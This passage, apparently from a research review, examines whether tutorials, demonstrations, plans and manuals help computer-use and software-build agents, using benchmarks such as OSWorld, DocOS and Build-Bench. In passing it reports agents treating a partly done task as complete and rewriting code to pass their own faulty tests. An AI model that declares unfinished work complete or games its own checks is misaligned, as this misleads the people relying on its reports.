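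R-WoM has the strongest later result for tutorials. Mei and colleagues averaged three runs and found that using tutorials for prediction also helped two other models, by 9.7 points for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and 2.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Qwen also gained 4.5 points from tutorials supplied as plain text, without prediction. The system did even better with passages people picked by hand, which suggests that better search would increase the benefit.

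However, Mei and colleagues chose the 85 tasks partly because tutorials for them existed, so the gain would probably be smaller on a sample that included undocumented tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R-WoM also called the model about five times as often as the plain agent did (9,460 calls versus 1,889).

### OSWorld in late 2026

Agents now complete most of OSWorld. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports a score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 5. A month earlier, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026) reported that an agent from a company in Zhejiang, China, led the benchmark's public ranking with 90.2%. The human baseline is 72.4%.

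Total scores don't show whether an agent looked anything up, so the evidence on whether leading agents still use a separate tutorial search is indirect. The best evidence comes from OS-Symphony's run with GPT-5, in which the main agent could request a tutorial at any point but did so only 35 times in 361 tasks. Yang and colleagues checked these searches by hand and judged 85% of them useful, or about 30. Even if every useful search had turned a failure into a success, searching would have added only about 8 points to the score. The true figure is probably well below that, since GPT-5 might have completed some of those tasks anyway. GPT-5-Mini, a weaker model, searched far more often.

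Strong models can also do well without an elaborate framework. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.84% by itself, about the same as Agent S3 with GPT-5. Leading agents probably no longer need a web search before every plan, only an occasional one. They would probably still benefit from searching for rare features that only an official manual explains, which are the subject of DocOS.

OSWorld can now show little of such a benefit, because an agent that completes 90.2% of its tasks fails only about 35, and some of those failures will have nothing to do with missing knowledge. Newer versions are harder. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports that Simular's current agent, Sai, scored 73% on OSWorld 2.0, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.57%.

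OSWorld-Pro divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to show where an agent goes wrong as well as whether it finishes. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on it. Dong identifies failures across models, including badly aimed clicks and actions that do nothing for the current subgoal. A good tutorial might prevent the unhelpful actions, but it would not correct the agent's aim.

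## The Google Slides experiment: recorded human steps grouped into subgoals

Agent S combined web instructions with a manager that divided the task among workers, which makes it hard to tell how much the division contributed. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) kept the human steps the same and changed only how they presented them to the model. The MIT researchers started from programming by demonstration, in which a person does a task once while software records every click and keystroke as a flat list of actions. They tested whether a language model makes better use of this list when a program first groups the actions into named subgoals.

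### One recording, five conditions

One of the tasks is to make a slide's title bold and set it to 36 points. As a flat list, the recording has seven steps:

1. Click the title's text box.
2. Press Ctrl+A.
3. Press Ctrl+B.
4. Click the font size menu.
5. Press Ctrl+A.
6. Type 36.
7. Press Enter.

Steps 2 and 5 are the same keystroke, but the first selects the title and the second selects the old font size. The grouped form has the same seven steps under three headings, which make the difference easier to see:

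- **Select the title:** steps 1 and 2
- **Apply bold:** step 3
- **Set the font size:** steps 4 to 7

Fixed rules determine where a group ends, for example when the person moves to another part of the screen or switches from navigating to typing. In the fullest version, annotations label each group as a reusable operation, the user's own input or a change of page. They also give the conditions that should hold before and after the group (the title is selected before and bold after) and mark values, such as 36, that would differ in another task.

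Xing and colleagues ran 85 Google Slides tasks three times in each of five conditions, 1,275 runs in total. A program checked the finished slides, and a task passed if at least two of its three runs succeeded.

The model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the request and any demonstration, then wrote all its commands for Google's programming interface at once instead of clicking through Google Slides. It had to translate any demonstrated keystrokes into these commands, and it couldn't look at the result and correct mistakes. The experiment therefore tests how well a model plans from a demonstration more than how well an agent acts, checks the result and adjusts.

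### Results on vague and precise requests

The researchers wrote 43 of the requests in loose, everyday language, such as asking for a slide to look more professional. The table compares each kind of demonstration with none. A win is a task that passed only with the demonstration, and a loss is one that passed only without it.

| Condition | Vague tasks passed (of 43) | Wins and losses against no demonstration | p-value |
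|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 33 (76.7%) | – | – |
| Flat list | 37 (86.0%) | 6 to 2 | 0.289 |
| Named subgoals with all annotations | 39 (90.7%) | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
| Named subgoals with type labels only | 39 (90.7%) | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
| Flat list with type labels | 37 (86.0%) | 6 to 2 | 0.289 |

The extra annotations made no difference to the number of tasks passed, and neither did type labels on a flat list.

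The other 42 requests stated exactly what to do, and the model passed 36 or 37 of them in every condition. Xing and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't need a demonstration when the request is already precise. Demonstrations did make three of these tasks possible, though. The model passed two others without a demonstration but failed them with every kind, because the recordings contained coordinates or colours that didn't fit the task.

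### Does grouping beat a flat list?

The paper's subtitle is "Hierarchical Structure Beats Flat Action Logs", but the significant result compares grouped steps with no demonstration at all. The test behind it ignores tasks that came out the same both ways. If the demonstration had no effect, each remaining task would be equally likely to be a win or a loss, so the chance of six tasks all going the same way is:

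**p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.031**

The grouped and flat lists gave different results on only two of the 43 tasks. Both favoured grouping, but the same calculation gives 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, which is no evidence of a real difference. The evidence is no stronger over all 85 tasks, where named subgoals without the extra annotations beat the flat list on three tasks and lost on one.

The next table shows every vague task where the overall result differed between no demonstration, the flat list and the fully annotated subgoals. Each figure is the number of successful runs out of three.

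| Task | No demonstration | Flat | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add contact details to slide 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Duplicate a slide and rename its title | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Use a sans-serif font throughout | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Add a Q&A slide at the end | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Make the body text a numbered list | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Add a blank slide at the end | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Make the title and subtitle consistent | 3 | 0 | 2 |
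| Make the slide look professional | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The flat list and the grouped version helped the model complete the same six additional tasks. On those six, the model succeeded in all 18 runs with the flat list and in 17 with the grouped version. The paper uses the contact-details task to illustrate how a model can misread a flat list, yet the model completed that task in all three flat-list runs.

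The whole difference comes from the last two tasks, which the model could already do without help. The flat list made it worse at both, and grouping the steps recovered most of the loss. For the title and subtitle, Xing and colleagues explain that the flat list mixed steps for the two pieces of text, and the model confused them. Two of the precisely worded tasks followed the same pattern. So grouping may make a demonstration less likely to mislead the model, which would be useful because a program can group the steps automatically. Confirming this would take a larger experiment, with about 130 vague tasks if differences kept appearing at the same rate and in the same direction.

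When asked to add a blank slide or change the font, the model seems to have lacked a working procedure, even though the requests were clear. It passed the vaguest task, making a slide look professional, every time without a demonstration. These results also don't fit well with the idea that demonstrations help because requests are vague.

Another comparison of layouts, with newer models, also found little effect. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, rewrote the same procedures for 30 tasks as general principles or as detailed checklists. Checklists scored 0.7 points higher than principles with GPT-5.5 and 6.7 points lower with DeepSeek V4-Flash, but both differences could be due to chance. Providing a procedure in any form raised scores by at least 18 points.

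### A demonstration of the task being tested

In the Google Slides experiment, each demonstration showed the same task the model then had to do. The demonstration was close to an oracle document, because the model never had to find the right recording or adapt one from a different job. This is much like recording the steps for a monthly report in order to produce the same report next month. The experiment didn't test whether a recording of one report would help with a different one.

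The main results of *Work2Skill* (2026) cover more software and four newer models, but have the same limit. *Work2Skill* recorded people successfully completing 350 desktop tasks. A model examined each recording and wrote a reusable procedure, replacing details specific to the demonstration with general descriptions. These procedures raised average scores by 3.1 to 7.5 points on 286 OSWorld tasks, depending on the model, and by 4.7 to 10.5 points on 64 personal office tasks. Because people had demonstrated these same tasks, the gains show that a model can turn a recording into useful instructions, but not how well those instructions carry over to other tasks.

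### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

A borrowed plan helps only if the agent follows it or has a good reason not to. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write plans before acting, then compared the plans with what the agents did. They used four benchmarks: simulated household jobs (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (WebArena and Mind2Web) and SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. They repeated the runs with three random seeds.

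Each model first chose one of four kinds of plan:

- **Predefined:** a fixed list of steps.
- **Sequential:** a list that the agent can revise after each step.
- **Hierarchical:** subgoals that divide into smaller tasks.
- **Search:** several competing plans.

The study's definition of a hierarchical plan excludes a flat sequence with descriptive headings, which is essentially what the grouped Google Slides demonstrations were.

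In the first test, an ordinary ReAct agent received the model's plan as part of its input. A program checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, agents followed the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The abstract gives 22% to 45%, which leaves out the lowest results. On WebArena, the range was 42% to 68%.

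Agents kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 kept to 31.5% of plans with four or five steps, 17.9% of those with six or seven, and 8.6% of those with eight to ten. A constant 77% chance of carrying out each step in its place would give roughly the same results, about 31%, 18% and 10%, so the number of steps alone may explain the drop. Agents also kept to hierarchical plans less often than sequential ones in most cases, but the hierarchical plans were usually about twice as long, so it isn't clear that the structure was the cause.

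These percentages are rough. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71% of them. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.35, where 1 is perfect, and the program's agreement with each was about the same. It is often hard to tell whether a run followed its plan, and leaving out an unnecessary step isn't a mistake.

### Making the harness enforce the plan

In the second test, Oota and colleagues controlled the order of work with a separate program for each kind of plan. The hierarchical program, for example, used a manager and workers, much like Agent S. The table shows success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

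| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% | 5.8% |
| Plan supplied as text | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% | 3.8% |
| Enforced: predefined | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 4.8% |
| Enforced: sequential | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% | 5.3% |
| Enforced: hierarchical | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% |
| Enforced: search | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% | 5.7% |
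| Enforced: the model's own choice | 72.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% | 5.1% |

Writing a plan and leaving the agent to follow it made little difference. In the paper's main results, enforcing the plan raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench, but these figures use whichever kind of plan turned out best on each benchmark. When the model had to choose the kind of plan itself, the rates were 72.1% and 41.5%.

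Making the agent follow a fixed list raised ALFWorld success by less than 8 points over supplying the plan as text, while dividing the work hierarchically raised it by 36, so following the list doesn't explain the improvement by itself. The search version could also try three or four plans from a fresh start and pick the best attempt. Extra attempts account for a small part of that gain, since the ordinary agent reached only 52.6% with three attempts and the same method of picking one.

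This is better evidence for decomposition than the Google Slides result, though it concerns dividing the work as well as the text. The effect also depends on the task, as the hierarchical version did worse on Mind2Web than having no plan.

### Plans that come from someone else

The models in that study wrote their own plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested plans written by people, though these were general routines, not recordings of a particular job. The standard plan for fixing a reported bug has four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change. The researchers examined 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent with four models, using this plan, six variations, and no plan.

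All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without it, even when they skipped parts of it. Repeating the plan every five steps helped further, which suggests that agents partly lose track of a plan as their record of commands and error messages grows.

Agents generally did worse with a plan that was missing a stage than with no plan. Part of that result comes from one older model, DeepSeek-R1, which often started writing its commands in the wrong format when the plan changed. Sensible additions to the plan could also hurt performance, as when DeepSeek-V3 was told to run the project's existing tests first and their long output distracted it from the bug. Agents fixed some bugs only without the standard plan, because when they followed it, they wrote a faulty test at the second stage and then kept changing the code to pass it.

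*UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent, applies regular reminders to demonstrations. Its harness divides a recorded demonstration into subtasks, each with a visible sign of completion. At every step, the agent sees a checklist of all the subtasks but detailed instructions only for the current one. The agent moves on when the screen shows that the subtask is complete, and it can depart from the instructions if they don't match the screen.

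In one test, the agent had to set which bullet a video game character fires. Without a demonstration, it changed a single copy of the character in one level and treated the task as complete. It changed the right object when given a demonstration that included opening the character's reusable template and checking for a confirmation icon.

On 33 long office tasks, with three runs each, demonstrations raised the number of fully successful runs from 17 to 35 out of 99. They also raised the average number of steps the agent took from 173 to 216, because without a demonstration it often stopped after finishing only part of a repetitive job. The experiment didn't test demonstrations that listed the steps without grouping them, so it doesn't show what the grouping into subtasks contributed.

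People made those 33 demonstrations by cleaning up a stronger agent's successful runs on the same tasks. The developers have also collected 45 human recordings of related but different tasks, which could show whether a demonstration transfers to another task. So far they have tried only ten of these recordings, in a pilot.

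## DocOS: looking up official manuals before using a desktop application

In the Google Slides experiment, the model received a recording of the right steps. For most rarely used features, the nearest equivalent is a page in the official manual. *DocOS* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find that page and follow its instructions.

DocOS, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is a benchmark of 817 tasks in 20 desktop applications. The tasks involve rarely used features that models are unlikely to know from training. One task is to create a run configuration (saved settings for starting a program) from a template in PyCharm, a Python code editor. The agent has 15 steps to find the official guide to run configurations in a web browser, then 50 steps to create one. Throughout, it sees only screenshots and works with a mouse and keyboard.

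The average task takes 6.7 steps when done correctly. Just over half of the tasks (420) come from PyCharm and a closely related tool, IntelliJ IDEA. Another 219 come from Blender, a 3D program, and Postman, which developers use to test web services. The other 16 applications account for only 178 tasks, so the overall scores mostly reflect performance on specialist tools.

### Measuring the search and the task separately

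DocOS has two measures for the search and one for the task:

- **Target page reached:** the share of tasks in which the address of the agent's last page contains the address of the expected page.
- **Path progress:** how much of the expected address the agent's page matches, reading from the left. An agent that opens the front page of PyCharm's manual and goes no further gets partial credit.
- **Task completion:** the share of tasks in which the agent achieves the user's goal. A language model judges this by comparing a log of the agent's actions with a list of reference steps.

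Liu and colleagues ran six models without documents, after their own search, and with an oracle document.

| Model | Target page reached | Completed without documents | Completed after own search | Completed with oracle document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2.48% | 16.70% | 17.31% | 17.98% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 2.89% | 10.18% | 10.96% | 12.04% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 1.54% | 5.27% | 5.58% | 5.81% |
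| GELab-Zero-4B | 3.23% | 4.25% | 4.36% | 4.83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.23% | 4.01% | 4.23% | 4.44% |
| Aguvis-7B | 0.00% | 1.91% | 1.95% | 2.10% |

For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the six, searching added 0.61 points, or about 5 of the 817 tasks. Compared with having no documents, the oracle document added 1.28 points, or about 10 tasks. The paper mostly discusses relative changes. It calls GELab-Zero-4B's 10.78% improvement from the oracle document substantial, but that is 0.47 points, or about four tasks.

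With two independent samples of 817 tasks, the standard error of the difference for UI-TARS would be almost 2 points, so its gains could easily be due to chance. But all six models improved at each stage, which suggests that documents help a little.

The number of tasks behind these scores is also uncertain. UI-TARS's 17.31% matches 90 out of 520, and three other models' scores after searching also match whole numbers out of 520. Their scores by difficulty fit 260 hard tasks, although DocOS has only 254. If these results come from 520 tasks, searching helped UI-TARS with about three of them, not five.

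### Finding the page and following it

Qwen3-VL-8B reached the target page in 42% of tasks, or about 345, but completed only 4%. With search, it completed about two more tasks than without documents. Giving it the oracle document removed the need to search but added only 0.43 points. In the formula from the Birdtray example, a 42% chance of finding the right text times a gain of 0.43 points gives a benefit of 0.18 points, close to the actual gain of 0.22. Better search could hardly have helped this model, because it completed few additional tasks even when given the right page.

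The other five models reached the target page in at most 3.23% of tasks. By the same formula, UI-TARS should have gained about 0.03 points from searching. It actually gained 0.61 points, and the difference must have come from other useful pages or from chance.

Four of the six models matched about half of the expected address on average, which suggests that they often reached the right manual but not the right page. Part of the difficulty is having to browse on screen at all. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) describes a desktop agent that avoids this by sending a how-to question to a model with built-in web search, which returns a short tutorial as text. That would help with finding instructions but not with following them on a screen, where even the oracle document added less than 2 points for every model. (In Build-Bench, where agents compile software by typing commands, the right instructions helped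 much more.)

### What went wrong

Liu and colleagues examined a random sample of failures and describe five types of error.

| Stage | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Opening the wrong page of the manual (the most common) | Snapping images into place in Blender's video editor |
| Search | Relying on an unofficial source | Using a third-party tutorial for Blender's Hook modifier |
| Search | Starting the task without searching | Cutting a shape with Blender's Knife Project tool |
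| Task | Failing to turn an instruction into the right action | Marking a folder for test code in PyCharm |
| Task | Working in the wrong place or mode | Changing an author into an editor in the reference manager Zotero, instead of adding an editor |

Two of these examples look more like scoring errors. In the snapping task, the agent ended on the Blender manual's page about snapping, but the expected page was about a sunbeam effect. A sample task for IntelliJ IDEA has the same fault, since its expected page comes from a game engine's manual. In the PyCharm task, the agent created the folder and marked it correctly, but the judge failed the attempt because the log didn't show the agent checking the folder's icon afterwards.

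Some reference steps are also impossible to complete or to check. One list ends with uploading a file to a support ticket, and another with exploring further components as "next steps". Human reviewers found that 12 of the 160 tasks they checked did not meet the paper's standards for clarity and feasibility. At that rate, about 60 of the 817 tasks would be faulty, far more than the number that documents helped any model complete. Faulty tasks and strict judging affect all three conditions, so they don't explain the small gains by themselves, but they could hide some of the benefit of the documents.

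The paper's account of task length is also hard to reconcile with its main results. It reports that most models with documents passed nearly all single-step tasks and almost none with more than four steps. Yet UI-TARS completed 17.32% of the medium tasks and 13.08% of the hard ones, all of which have at least five steps. The paper also reports that the pass rate on single-step tasks was near zero without documents. If documents helped UI-TARS go from passing almost none of these tasks to almost all of them, its total gain would be possible only if DocOS had about five single-step tasks.

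### Stronger models

The six models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The larger Qwen3-VL-32B had the same problem in an additional test, reaching the target page in 45.66% of tasks but completing only 6.21%. Current leading models are much better at using a desktop. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completes about 37% of tasks in five OSWorld applications, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on the whole benchmark, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Testing models of that strength on DocOS would show whether they also have difficulty following a manual.

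The closest evidence comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*. They gave agents a tutorial for each of 360 OSWorld tasks and 169 tasks in scientific software. For 110 of the OSWorld tasks, a person found a tutorial online and confirmed that it worked. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the others after searching the web and looking at the opening screen. The table shows averages over three runs.

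| Model | Tasks | Without tutorial | With tutorial | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OSWorld | 34.5% | 45.6% | +11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | OSWorld | 44.9% | 51.7% | +6.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OSWorld | 65.7% | 68.2% | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Scientific software | 14.8% | 36.1% | +21.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Scientific software | 29.0% | 44.2% | +15.2 |

On everyday software, the strongest model gained the least of any model, but it still gained 15 points on scientific software. This supports the idea behind DocOS that instructions help most with unfamiliar features.

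Qwen3-VL-8B gained 11.1 points here but only 0.43 on DocOS. One likely reason is that a separate model, trained to locate elements on the screen, chose where to click here. Another is that Gemini could name the actual files, columns and menus in each task, while a manual describes a feature in general terms. On the 110 tasks with both kinds of tutorial, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 63.8% without a tutorial, 68.7% with the human-verified one and 74.7% with Gemini's. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger model working out the task in advance rather than from the online material it read.

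R-WoM uses tutorials to predict what each action will do. Nguyen and colleagues found that such predictions added little or nothing once both the agent and the judge choosing between its actions had a tutorial, so R-WoM's earlier gains may have come mainly from the tutorials themselves.

*A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) found that official documentation did not help agents that controlled eight desktop applications by writing code, and so did not have to aim clicks. Adding the documentation changed success rates by between −1.9 and +1.4 points, with the largest drop for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models (from 77.4% to 75.5%). Unlike the DocOS tasks, these were not chosen for their rare features, and the agents had some reference material even without the added documentation. With the documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 also spent more of its effort on exploring, which includes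 reading, and less on the work itself.

### Turning the manual into a plan

A smaller agent might do better if another model first turned the manual into steps. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best model on DocOS. A 27-billion-parameter model writes a plan from the relevant sections of the manual and the opening screen. On OSWorld's spreadsheet tasks, the plan raised success from 14.47% to 25.53%, or about five more tasks out of 47. The result with the plan comes from a single run, and scores without it varied widely between runs.

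In one task, UI-TARS without a plan repeated the same three clicks 16 times until it ran out of steps. A plan based on the manual included a keyboard shortcut for the cell-formatting window, and the agent finished in five steps. A plan written without the manual also worked but took seven steps. Some of the improvement in success rates may therefore come from the larger model's own knowledge.

Amazon's Plan-Grounded GUI (graphical user interface) Agent, or PGGA, applies the same idea to device support, such as changing a phone's settings. Hsiung, Chen and colleagues tested it on 57 iPhone tasks in *PGGA*. GPT-5.4 searches the web and writes a numbered plan that takes account of the current screen. For example, the plan for changing the phone's language to Spanish starts with opening Settings, then General, then Language & Region. The agent compares this plan with each new screen to choose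 its next action.

For comparison, the researchers also supplied plans that a model had written from a recording of the correct actions. These plans reveal more of the answer than an oracle document does, since the agent still has to adapt a manual page to the task.

| Agent | No plan | Plan from web search | Plan from correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 1 of 57 (1.75%) | 2 (3.51%) | 2 (3.51%) |
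| PGGA-2B | 4 (7.02%) | 11 (19.30%) | 31 (54.39%) |
| GTA1-7B | 0 (0.00%) | 17 (29.82%) | 26 (45.61%) |

PGGA-2B is ShowUI-2B with extra training on website tasks, each paired with a written plan. With the best plans, it completed 31 tasks, while ShowUI-2B completed two. Even a small model therefore seems able to learn to follow written steps, though general practice with websites may account for part of the improvement.

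GTA1-7B had no such training. With the best plans, it chose the right type of action (tap, type or scroll) in 99.59% of steps, but the right element on the screen in only 82.99%. Without a plan, those figures were 98.76% and 40.66%, and it completed no tasks, so the plans mainly improved its choice of element. Hsiung and colleagues present the difference between the two scores with plans as a gap between knowing what to do and finding it on the screen. However, the score for action type isn't good evidence of knowing what to do, because it was almost as high without a plan.

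Small errors on each step also add up over a task. With the best plans, GTA1-7B got 82.57% of steps completely right. At that rate, it would complete a typical four-step iPhone task about 45% of the time, which is close to its actual score. It would complete a DocOS task of average length about 28% of the time, even with a perfect plan.

Plans from web search were much less useful to PGGA-2B than to GTA1-7B. Hsiung and colleagues think that PGGA-2B follows a plan too literally, so a missing or misplaced step can make the whole task fail, while GTA1-7B can sometimes ignore or repair the mistake. The six-task difference between the two is weak evidence, because the test covered only 57 tasks on one model of phone. If the difference holds up, training an agent to follow instructions closely could also make it more vulnerable to bad ones.

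## Build-Bench: following developers' instructions to compile software

On DocOS, even the correct page of the manual added less than 2 points to an agent's score, perhaps because the agents had trouble clicking in the right place. That problem disappears when the job is to compile a program from source code, as in the Birdtray example. The agent works by typing commands, and the developers have often written down which commands to type. Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Build-Bench*, measured how much those instructions help on 148 projects in C and C++, most of them little known. (*Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (2025) describes a different benchmark, also called "Build-bench", in which a model repairs packages that stop building on another type of processor.)

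### A random sample of C and C++ projects

Zhang and colleagues started from the C and C++ repositories on GitHub. They removed copies of other projects, anything that looked like homework or a tutorial, and projects with fewer than 50 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). They then drew 385 projects at random, the usual sample size for estimating a percentage to within 5 points.

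People tried to build all 385 projects and succeeded with 148. The rest were written for another operating system, contained nothing worth building, lacked essential files, or produced errors that nobody on the team could fix. The benchmark therefore covers only projects that people can compile, a minority even among projects with some following. With 148 projects instead of 385, the margin of error on a score widens from 5 points to about 8.

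Twelve graduate students spent roughly 150 hours labelling the projects. They found build instructions for 136 of them. For 39 of those 136, the instructions were outside the repository, for example on a separate website. (A test of retrieval in the paper's appendix counts only 18 such projects.)

The students also listed the compiled files that each build should produce. A build is a strict success if every file on the list exists, and a flexible success if at least one does. Earlier tools counted a build as successful if it produced any compiled file, which is too generous because failed builds often leave a few behind. In one run with OpenAI's o3-mini, 79.9% of projects produced some compiled file, but only 63.1% were strict successes. The strict test checks only file names, so it can't show that the program works. All success rates below are strict.

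### Why famous projects are a poor test

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CompileAgent*, had already built an agent for this job and tested it on 100 projects. They chose projects with many stars, more than 8,000 on average, and considered whether each had a clear guide to compiling it. The set includes FFmpeg, OpenSSL, Redis and SQLite. CompileAgent, running on GPT-4o, compiled 89% of the projects. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on Build-Bench with the same model, it compiled about 50%.

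Zhang and colleagues suspect that models have memorized how to build well-known software. If so, a high score on famous projects doesn't show how well an agent would follow the instructions for an unfamiliar one. More than 99% of C and C++ projects on GitHub have fewer than 500 stars.

Lesser-known projects may also be harder to build for reasons unrelated to memorization. Rule-based tools offer a rough check because they don't rely on memorized information. Oss-Fuzz-Gen compiled 25% of Hu and colleagues' projects, and GHCC compiled 10.1% of Build-Bench's. The comparison is loose because the tools differ, but it suggests that at least part of the fall from 89% to 50% comes from harder projects.

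Missing instructions probably explain little of it. In the famous set, about 70% of projects have a guide in the repository, 20% have one elsewhere and 10% have none. For Build-Bench, the students counted 66%, 26% and 8%.

### Finding the instructions

OSS-Build-Agent, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, looks for instructions before it tries to compile anything. A language model carries out this procedure:

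1. Read the README.
2. Extract whatever concerns building the program on Linux, such as commands and required libraries.
3. Judge whether this is enough to compile the project. If it is, stop.
4. If not, choose up to three promising links, either to other files in the repository or to web pages, and read them.
5. Add what they contain and go back to step 3. Stop after three rounds in any case.

The model reads at most nine linked pages per project. It is instructed to ignore licences, community support and guides for other uses of the software. If the README has no build instructions, the model must still look for links that might lead to them.

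Zhang and colleagues start with the README because they saw that CompileAgent's search agents, given a list of the repository's files, usually picked a build script such as a Makefile. These scripts are long and written for machines, and after reading one the agents often failed to go on to the documentation. On 130 projects where the students had recorded the address of the instructions, OSS-Build-Agent reached the right page in 73.8% of cases and CompileAgent in 46.2%, both with GPT-4o.

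### Running commands and repairing errors

Two agents then do the compiling. One writes a complete sequence of commands to install the libraries, configure the project and compile it. The other runs the sequence in a fresh container with Ubuntu 22.04 and returns the output. If something has failed, the first agent writes a new sequence:

**next commands = model(instructions, earlier commands, their results)**

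The loop ends when the build succeeds or when the model gives up or runs out of turns. CompileAgent instead issues one command at a time, and it can search the web or have three agents discuss a difficult error until they agree.

The loop can make up for some missing documentation. HED, a ten-year-old project in the benchmark, uses names from version 3 of the image library OpenCV that version 4 changed, so, like Birdtray with CMake 4, it no longer compiles on a current system. The compiler gave an error for the unrecognised name `CV_LOAD_IMAGE_COLOR`. OSS-Build-Agent replaced it with the new name, `IMREAD_COLOR`, throughout the source files and compiled the project. The error message didn't include the new name, so the model probably learned it in training.

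### What the instructions were worth

Zhang and colleagues tested four ways of supplying instructions to OSS-Build-Agent running on o3-mini.

| Retrieval | Projects compiled | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | – |
| Standard | 58.8% | +10.8 |
| Following links | 63.1% | +15.1 |
| Perfect | 68.2% | +20.2 |

Standard retrieval cuts the documentation into short passages and returns those closest in meaning to the query. Perfect retrieval gives the agent the correct instructions, like an oracle document. The system starts from the README even without retrieval, so the gains come mostly from text elsewhere or from having a model pick out the relevant parts.

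The oracle gain of 20 points is far larger than any gain on DocOS. It is about 3.5 times its standard error of 5.7 points (for two independent samples of 148), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The formula from the Birdtray example fits the link-following result well. With o3-mini, this method found the right page for 72.8% of the projects that had instructions. If wrong text does no harm:

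benefit = 0.728 × 20.2 = 14.7 points

The actual gain was 15.1. This suggests that reading the wrong pages did little harm to o3-mini's results, though the test is too small to rule out a loss of a few points.

The same calculation overestimates the gain from standard retrieval. That method found the right source slightly more often, in 77.2% of cases, which predicts a gain of 15.6 points, but the actual gain was 10.8. The most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues counted standard retrieval as successful if any one of its top five passages came from the right source. Such a passage might contain the command to compile the program but omit the list of libraries to install first. Irrelevant passages may also have misled the agent. The shortfall is only about seven projects, so it could also be due to chance.

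Following links rarely led o3-mini to instructions outside the repository. Of the 18 projects in the appendix's test with instructions elsewhere, it found the right page for one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found five, and standard retrieval found none. One extra page can't explain o3-mini's 4.3-point lead over standard retrieval, which could also be due to chance. If the lead is real, it probably comes from reading whole pages and condensing them.

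Tests of CompileAgent give some evidence that outside pages help. When Hu and colleagues stopped it from opening web pages linked from the documentation, but still let it summarise files in the repository, its success rate on their famous projects fell from 89% to 77%. Removing the web search for error messages lowered the rate by 5 points, and removing the panel discussion lowered it by 18. Zhang and colleagues saw a different pattern on Build-Bench, where CompileAgent's main agent rarely called the panel and tended to stop when it hit an error.

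Better search could add only about 5 points to o3-mini's link-following score. Almost a third of the projects failed even with perfect retrieval.

### Six models, and one model three times

The results for o3-mini are the most favourable in the study. The next table compares a single attempt using the README, the repair loop without retrieval, and the loop with link-following.

| Model | One attempt | Repair loop | Loop and retrieval | Change from retrieval (points) |
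|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.4% | 38.5% | 53.0% | +14.5 |
| o3-mini | 33.1% | 48.0% | 63.1% | +15.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 64.1% | 67.6% | +3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.5% | 55.4% | 58.1% | +2.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.8% | 58.8% | 60.8% | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 35.8% | 57.4% | 34.2% | −23.2 |

GPT-4o's score with retrieval is the average of three runs, which scored 45.6%, 54.7% and 58.8%. That is a spread of 13 points with the same model, system and projects. Zhang and colleagues say the scores vary because the model can follow different links each time and because small differences in its early commands grow over the course of a build. With that much variation, gains of 2 to 3.5 points are not evidence of a benefit. CompileAgent's 50.7% also falls inside the range of the three runs, so it isn't clear that OSS-Build-Agent's better retrieval made it the better system. OSS-Build-Agent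 also cost more, at $0.34 per project compared with $0.16 for CompileAgent.

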